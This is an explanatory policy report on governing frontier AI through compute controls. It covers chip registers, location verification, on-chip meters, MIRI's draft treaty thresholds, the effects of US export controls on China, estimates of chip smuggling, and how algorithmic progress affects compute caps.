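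The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. Congress has banned neither, so the groups will have to show that existing law prohibits them. The executives' warnings may help prove that the companies knew of the danger, but knowing that a product is dangerous does not in itself make developing it illegal.

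The companies could also invoke the First Amendment, because a court order is the classic form of prior restraint. The groups could reply that they want to stop a dangerous business activity, not the publication of ideas. Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to halt an entire industry while Congress was considering bills on the subject, and could order specific safeguards instead. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had filed a response.

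## How could a government control access to computing power?

Limits on chips would face fewer legal obstacles in America than limits on research, and they would probably be easier to enforce. Sastry and colleagues gave the first full statement of the argument in 2024. They point to four properties of compute:

- **Inspectors can detect it.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. It needs a large building with heavy cooling equipment, though a government could try to hide one underground.
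- **Owners can withhold it.** Whoever holds a chip can refuse to rent it out or simply unplug it, and two people can't use the same operations at once.
- **Officials can count it.** Chips have known speeds, so a regulator can work out how large a model a cluster could train in a month. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team nearly so well.
- **Few firms make it.** A rule that binds a handful of companies can affect almost every advanced chip in the world.

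By comparison, Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms low for both detection and exclusion.

The supply chain for AI chips was still narrow when Scher and colleagues described it in November 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants could run the process most AI chips required. Two or three companies dominated the special memory these chips use. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own emerging supply chain already produced some notable AI chips.

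This concentration may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that governments could lose the leverage it gives them by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. The dates are rough, but they matter because some of the proposed controls would take years to build.

### How ready are the controls?

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness in April 2026. "Deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, so it helps to compare them with those Barnett and colleagues gave nine months earlier.

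| Control | Rating by Ansari | Rating by Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Deployable for reporting, requires R&D if chips enforce them | High |
| Chip registers | Near-term | High for tracking shipments |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Near-term | Not rated |
| Location verification | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Low for hardware |
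| On-chip meters and off-switches | Requires R&D | Low |
| Physical inspections | Deployable | High |

The two broadly agree that governments could introduce the administrative controls soon, but that the controls that would work even if a chip's owner can't be trusted don't exist yet.

### Thresholds, registers and identity checks

A compute threshold is the easiest control to adopt, because it is only a number in a law, but it is hard to find out who has crossed it. The European Union relies on developers to report their own compute totals, as the United States did under Joe Biden's 2023 order until January 2025. Ansari found that neither had an independent technical way to check the figures.

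A chip register would help regulators check such reports. Each AI chip would carry a unique identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer in the register. If a data centre had bought 10,000 chips but inspectors found only 8,000, the owner would have to explain the difference. Engineers have yet to settle how to mark a chip cheaply without damaging it. Unregistered factories are a smaller worry, because advanced chips are so hard to make that a secret factory could hardly come near the state of the art.

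The register would show who owns the chips, but most AI developers rent theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A rule could require these companies to verify the identity and stated purpose of anyone renting a large amount of compute, much as banks must check who their customers are. The 2023 order required such checks for foreign customers. Cloud companies could also warn a regulator when a customer's chip-hours approached a threshold. They already record chip-hours for billing, so they would not have to read the customer's code or data.

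A customer could evade these checks by splitting the work between providers. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Ansari cites an analysis in which a customer disguises the same training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Providers would have to share records to notice the pattern. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to fool it. Identity checks also miss companies that own their chips.

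### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would reveal whether a buyer had moved a chip to a forbidden country. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't appear closer than it is.

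Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for locating chips would cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. But the method shows only where a chip is, so it would not detect a forbidden model being trained on chips in an approved building.

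Congress has been considering such a requirement since May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the Chip Security Act would make companies such as Nvidia include location technology in AI chips before exporting them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so and had nothing in writing, but the demonstration on H100s makes his account plausible.

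Nvidia has also said that it wants no "kill switches" or "spyware" in its chips. According to *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page with the same name as the bill, the text does not require anything that would hinder a chip's operation. The bill might even be too weak. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who can predict an audit can move the evidence first. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent the same problem.

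In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill might include the measure. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

### Controls built into the chip

The most ambitious proposals would build enforcement into the chips. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that AI chips are easier to manage than enriched uranium because they can include their own security features. A regulator could license a chip for a set amount of computation, after which it would need new permission. The regulator could also limit the size of clusters by restricting which other chips each chip can connect to.

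Ansari compares three ways to build a meter:

- **Many small blocks.** Thousands of security circuits across the chip each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. At zero, a circuit disables part of the chip until it receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but an attacker could get at every one of them.
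- **One guard processor.** A second processor in a sealed case checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could protect this more easily, but it might slow the chip down, and a single flaw could defeat it.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its own operations. Using those counters would be cheapest and least secure, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and owners can reach them through the chip's basic software.

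Aguirre is encouraged that many mobile phones already refuse unapproved software and become useless to a thief. This is good evidence that a chip can enforce a rule, but weaker evidence that it can do so against a government with a laboratory and years to work on the problem. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another but do not protect the chip from physical attack.

Ansari argues that a meter need not be impossible to break. A state could dissect a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be too expensive. The chips would only have to show signs of tampering that an inspector could find later, as seals do at nuclear plants. A more serious danger is a hidden flaw that somebody might insert at the factory, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

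Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they began in early 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and 2035, and by then the supply chain might be less concentrated. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could instead retrofit chips that are already being tracked, which would take one or two years.

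Until then, strict enforcement would depend on inspectors visiting data centres. They can compare the chips with the register, watch for changes and ask what the machines are used for. This needs no new technology, but inspectors can't be at every site at once. Power meters could help them choose which sites to visit. However, a climate simulation can use as much electricity as AI training, and no published study shows how often power readings would cause false alarms.

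### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI combines training thresholds with a limit on how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites. They treat the numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

| Size of the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about 15 days |
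| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | About 15 days to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless officials grant an exception | More than about four years |

A government could require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The limit would be in H100-equivalents, so it would allow fewer chips of a faster type.

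The last column shows why the draft combines the two kinds of limit. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and training typically uses perhaps half of that. Sixteen chips would therefore manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Reaching 10²² FLOP would take 1.25 million seconds, or about 15 days. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or about four years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could easily pass the monitoring threshold in secret, but would need years to complete a prohibited run.

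Scher and colleagues' own figures are 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. Two years is a smaller margin, and ten hidden clusters working together without losing efficiency could finish in about ten weeks. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if their owner links them to work together, wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover the link.

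A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. Governments could not recall those models, but they could try to stop anyone from substantially improving them.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of every chip in them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Chip factories would also be monitored, and would have to stop making AI chips if officials could not track the output.

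Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Inspectors could require the chips to be connected only by slow network cables, which would hinder training more than inference because training needs far more communication between chips, at least with the methods of 2025. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, owners would have to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 16-chip limit is well below the size they are confident governments could detect. The limit would still give police a clear rule to apply when they found a small cluster through an informant or a sales record.

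### What would compute controls cost?

The most direct harm is to privacy. Records of what people compute can reveal their business plans or their health, and stricter controls require inspectors to see more. Under the draft agreement, a hospital that wanted to train a model on patients' scans using more than 10²² FLOP would have to give the agreement's staff supervised access to all the training data. The staff could not take the data away, and the hospital would log what they looked at. Some patients would still object, particularly to officials from a foreign government seeing their scans.

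Sastry and colleagues also warn that secrets collected through monitoring could leak. A regulator that knew how every leading developer trained its models would be a very attractive target for spies, and its staff might later work for a rival developer. A leak could spread the methods the government wanted to contain. Off-switches are also risky, because a hacker who stole the licensing keys might shut down data centres that hospitals or banks relied on.

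The economic cost depends mostly on where the government sets its limits. AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a narrow rule would leave nearly all computing unaffected. The 2023 order's identity checks applied to customers who rented enough compute for 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues estimate that this much compute costs at least $100 million, and their assumptions of $5.60 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of full speed give about $520 million. Universities and start-ups do not spend that much on one model.

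By the same calculation, 10²² FLOP costs about $52,000, which a research grant could cover. A university department that used slightly more compute than that to train a model would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If it had three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building, it would also exceed the hardware limit and might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Researchers already rent remote chips, so the move would be tolerable, but waiting for two rival governments to approve an experiment would be a much heavier burden, especially for a student with a deadline.

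A government could offset some of this by giving academics time on public supercomputers, which the United States has begun to do. It could also permit whole classes of harmless work. The draft allows such exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but they would not help a theorist whose work has no particular application.

Another objection is that licensing centralises control, so whoever issues the licences can withhold them for bad reasons. Officials might favour large companies or punish critics. Countries that import chips would be reluctant to let a foreign government switch off their data centres, a power that international nuclear inspectors have never had over reactors. One proposal would require a majority of governments in a group to approve each licence. This would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked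 out the design in detail.

Sastry and colleagues propose four safeguards in addition to exempting small-scale and non-AI computing. The first is privacy-preserving technology, which would ideally let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. The second is to reserve advance controls for harms too large to repair afterwards, and the third is to review the thresholds at least once a year. The fourth is to write protections into law, such as limits on what officials may ask for, public reports and a right to go to court.

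These safeguards work well with a reporting rule for the largest developers, but a long halt would make it harder to exempt small-scale computing. MIRI sets low limits because it fears that even a fairly small run could eventually produce something dangerous, so it can't exempt everyone whom Sastry and colleagues would leave alone. The right to go to court would also offer less protection if chips stopped working as soon as a licence expired, since a laboratory might go months without its machines before winning its case. A law could keep the licence in force during an appeal, except in emergencies, which a judge would have to confirm within days.

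## What have export controls on AI chips achieved?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the only large real-world test so far of limiting access to compute. Because American companies can still buy the chips freely, the results can show how well a government can keep chips from a determined buyer, but not whether limiting everyone's compute would slow AI overall.

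### From October 2022 to December 2026

The 2022 rule required a licence to export chips above certain performance limits to China, so Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. A year later the Commerce Department changed the limits and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated (*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

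Policy towards China itself changed direction several times in between:

- **April 2025.** The government required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls.
- **July 2025.** It allowed H20 sales again, but China then restricted imports of the chip.
- **December 2025.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
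- **January 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. Officials would consider each application instead of presuming refusal, and China could receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers had.
- **February 2026.** Nvidia had still not sold a single H200 to China, an export enforcement official told Congress, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

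The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and deals mainly with rented chips. Exporters already needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but Chinese companies could generally rent other companies' chips in countries such as Malaysia. Now exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned users, according to Morrison Foerster. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence for their Chinese customers.

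"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a standard measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at half their full speed, that many chips would take about ten months to train a model using 10²⁵ operations. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

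The rule had quick effects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks reportedly froze loans for related projects (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). But the policy could change again. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls robustly, and considers a middle path more likely.

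### What did officials want?

Officials have given several aims for the controls, and the results look very different depending on which aim they are judged by. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the November rule is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the AI Diffusion Rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions. The stated aims of the January 2026 rule include preserving American "technological superiority" and ensuring that China's advanced computing does not exceed America's.

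The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training models close to the frontier. The United States has kept a very large lead in compute, which meets the modest aim of January 2026, though the controls may not be the main reason for the lead. None of the official aims was to slow AI worldwide.

### How much compute does China have?

About 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. The group relies on customs records, which are useful because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If 18% of the chips provide 10% of the compute, the average chip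 in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

Other estimates count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them, along with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| What the estimate counts | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
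| Compute acquired since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
| All compute that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and rented chips abroad | About 14% (2.8 million of 20 million H100-equivalents) |

ChinaTalk's figure could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Even at 4.8 million, China would have less than a quarter of the total. But the controls don't account for all of the difference. American companies would probably have bought most of the chips anyway, because they spend far more on AI and earn far more from it. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

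### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it on the assumption that investigators detect only about a quarter of the trade, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, which gave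 about 700,000. For 2024, it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers and that each might sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. For example, the detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and nobody has a good way to narrow that range. Earlier estimates offer little independent support. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but Epoch AI borrowed parts of that model, and a ChinaTalk analyst based a third estimate on it.

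Trade statistics are a separate source of evidence on smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China in 2024 and 2025, while China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia. Such gaps don't always indicate smuggling, because countries record trade differently and the figures include ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues reply that recent servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

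They also claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million of them. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the figure may include chips smuggled in 2026. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip trade and has not published all its evidence.

The prices help to explain why people smuggle. Before the April 2025 restriction, Chinese buyers had spent almost $18 billion on H20s that were together about as fast as 220,000 H100s. They therefore paid about $82,000 for the speed of one H100. In the largest alleged smuggling case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, with the speed of roughly 141,000 H100s. That is about $18,000 for the same speed. Smuggled chips may sell for up to twice the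 manufacturer's price, but a company that wanted to train models would still find them much cheaper than H20s. (The H20 is better value for running models, because it has fast memory.)

The smuggling could make stricter controls harder to impose later. *The Closing Window* warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so a government that wanted to move all large clusters into monitored sites might not know where they are. Export controls without a chip register can therefore lead to hidden hardware that a later agreement would have to find.

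### Has China replaced the missing chips?

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei is now its main Chinese rival, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia is growing faster. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States.

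Huawei's largest sites are also much smaller than America's. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

These numbers suggest that China can't yet replace the chips it can't import. But the shortage has more than one cause. IFP attributes Huawei's low output to separate American and allied controls on chipmaking machines. If that is right, a ban on chip sales would have achieved much less without those controls. China has also chosen to keep out some American chips, such as the H20.

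Some Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips limits them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on the next generation. Developers who are behind have some incentive to blame a shortage, but Lin's account is consistent with estimates of China's compute.

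### What does a three-month gap show?

Despite this shortage, the best Chinese models are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts test scores from different years on a common scale. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 about 93 days before, so the Chinese model was about three months behind.

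The figure depends on the date and the tests used. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months, based on an Epoch AI index and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different periods by a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was made. All these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep private.

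Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so the three months can't be taken as their effect. Chinese companies might have drawn level or taken the lead, in which case the controls set them back by at least three months. Or they might have been just as far behind for other reasons, such as having less money. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on the same index, almost twice as far as Kimi.

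Compute shares are also a poor guide to the expected gap. Suppose a developer has a seventh of its rival's compute and must wait for better methods to make up the difference. If methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, it will be about 21 months behind (log 7 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.8 years). *The Closing Window* cites estimates of algorithmic progress as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the wait to under six months. A Chinese company can also reduce the gap by putting a larger share of its chips into one model, and by learning from papers and the outputs of better models.

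The gap also describes only the best model that a country has. A shortage of chips may do more to restrict how many people can use that model and how many experiments the country's researchers can run. Lin's complaint was about research, which suffers when customers need the same chips.

### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters say the controls bought time and limited the scale on which China could use AI. The best evidence for this is that buyers pay well above the normal price for smuggled chips, which they would not do if they could easily get enough legally. China's small share of compute and Huawei's low output also fit this claim. The controls might have achieved more with better enforcement, since smugglers supplied so many chips and companies could rent others abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists other parts of the supply chain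 that stayed open to China, including some manufacturing equipment and open-source technology.

Critics reply that the controls pushed Chinese companies to get more out of limited computing power and pushed China to build its own chip industry. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* reports that companies began to optimise their work for weaker chips and that China increased its own semiconductor research. DeepSeek is the usual example. It trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, and published many of the methods it used to work around the chip's limits.

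The argument about efficiency is plausible, but every AI company wants to save compute, including those with plenty of it. The argument about domestic supply is weaker for now, given how little Huawei produces. China also set out to make more of its own chips years before 2022. IFP expects China to protect demand for Huawei's chips whatever America sells, and China's restrictions on the H20 support that view. But a chip industry takes a long time to build, so the critics could still prove right in the 2030s.

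Both readings may be partly true, and how much the second one matters depends on the government's aim. Efficient Chinese methods do limited harm if the aim is to stay ahead of China, because American companies can use the published ones on far more chips. But that use speeds up American AI development, which is a problem if the aim is to slow AI everywhere.

Better records of how Chinese companies use compute would help to separate these two effects. If chip shortages make companies more efficient, Chinese models should need less compute than American models of the same ability released at the same time, and the difference should be largest at the companies with the fewest chips. If the controls mainly limit scale, those companies should run fewer large experiments, ration access to their models or charge more for it. To judge the effect on domestic chip supply, researchers would have to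 compare Huawei's output with what China had planned before October 2022.

The November rule may help test how much rented chips matter. Data centres that serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, and many may lose those customers at once. If rented chips were important, Chinese releases should fall further behind over the following months, while releases from open-weight developers outside China, such as Amazon, should not. If the gap stays the same, Chinese companies may have found other chips or learned to manage with fewer, and distinguishing between these explanations would require data on smuggling and training runs.

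## Would limits on computing power hold if research continued?

A compute limit caps the number of operations, but better methods keep increasing the capability gained from each one. For example, a better optimiser reaches the same accuracy in fewer steps, and a model with a better architecture learns more from each piece of text. These savings multiply. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

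MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, because those chips would need about four years to reach that limit. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today and better methods cut that requirement to a third each year. After four years it would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which the same chips could perform in 18 days. The draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, which is only slightly less.

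| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time on 16 H100s after one year | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.9 years | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 years | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 24 days | 1.1 |

The highest rate could hardly last. Four years of it would shorten the original four-year run to about ten seconds.

### Why do estimates range from 3 to 60?

*The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which measured how well language models predict text after pretraining. It found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months.

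Studies based on test scores also capture improvements made after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on one scale, estimates progress at about sixfold a year. The improvements from later training can be large. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. A study that measured only prediction would therefore find almost no progress between them.

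Test scores can also exaggerate progress. Later developers may train on material that resembles the tests, or on the outputs of better models, so they can match an old result with less computing power than they would need to reach a new one. The higher rates are therefore more relevant to a hidden team trying to reproduce an existing capability than to one seeking a capability nobody has reached.

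The rate at which methods improve may also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's own measurements of how well its models predict text, and found that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of this, so it does not mean that methods are improving seven times faster.

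### How much compute does a new method take?

If researchers needed large clusters to invent better methods, a cap on compute would also slow the progress that undermines the cap. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. For each innovation, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and, where he could, recorded the speed of the hardware.

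About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. The share was about the same under a cap on total operations equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The transformer would have fit easily under either cap. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which a single H100 running at half speed could perform in less than a day.

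A cap on operations and a cap on hardware stop different work. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so they can be checked without training a whole model. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, is one of these, but its inventors used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would therefore have blocked ZeRO, even though a cap on operations would have allowed it.

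Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. They might slow it more in future, because experiments are using more compute. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible number of operations, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware speed rose about 2.1-fold a year. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

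The study has several limitations:

- **Missing experiments.** Papers rarely report failed attempts, and other teams often do the work of proving a method at large scale. The true cost of an innovation is therefore higher than the figures suggest.
- **Missing methods.** The list leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything that happens after pretraining.
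- **Equal weights.** A minor adjustment counts as much as the transformer, so losing half the innovations might mean losing much more or much less than half the progress.
- **Plentiful compute.** The researchers had little reason to economise. Under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small computers.

The last point makes a cap look less effective, while the missing experiments make it look more effective. Barnett's figures can't show which matters more, but they show that researchers can develop an important idea with very little hardware.

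### Methods that pay off only at scale

An idea that takes few resources to invent may still be of little use to someone with few chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, at a range of small sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach an easy target, and about a 29th as much to reach a harder one. By extending these trends, they estimated that the transformer's advantage had reached several hundredfold by 2023.

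Gundlach and colleagues found one other large gain that grows with scale. It came from correcting, in 2022, a mistaken rule that developers had used to balance a model's size against its amount of training data. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones. Together the two changes account for 88% of the improvement they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other changes they tested, such as new optimisers, each saved less than half the compute, and their combined saving was smaller than their separate savings would suggest.

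Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute levels of 2023, new methods had reduced the compute needed by a total of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reduction might be only 20-fold. Someone confined to small runs would gain much less from new methods than the progress of the largest companies suggests. Researchers might also overlook a promising method because it could look mediocre until they tried it on a large cluster. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

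*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, estimates this effect from an earlier version of their figures. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP since 2017, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that slower progress would still have come from the transformer. Forethought also cites later evidence on "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues credited it with a constant twofold saving, but other studies found savings of 7- to 20-fold that grow with scale.

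These findings support compute limits, but they apply more narrowly than they first appear to. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is well above the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. Researchers working under that ceiling could have discovered the transformer and obtained nearly all the gains in the study. The ceiling would mainly block future methods that need larger runs.

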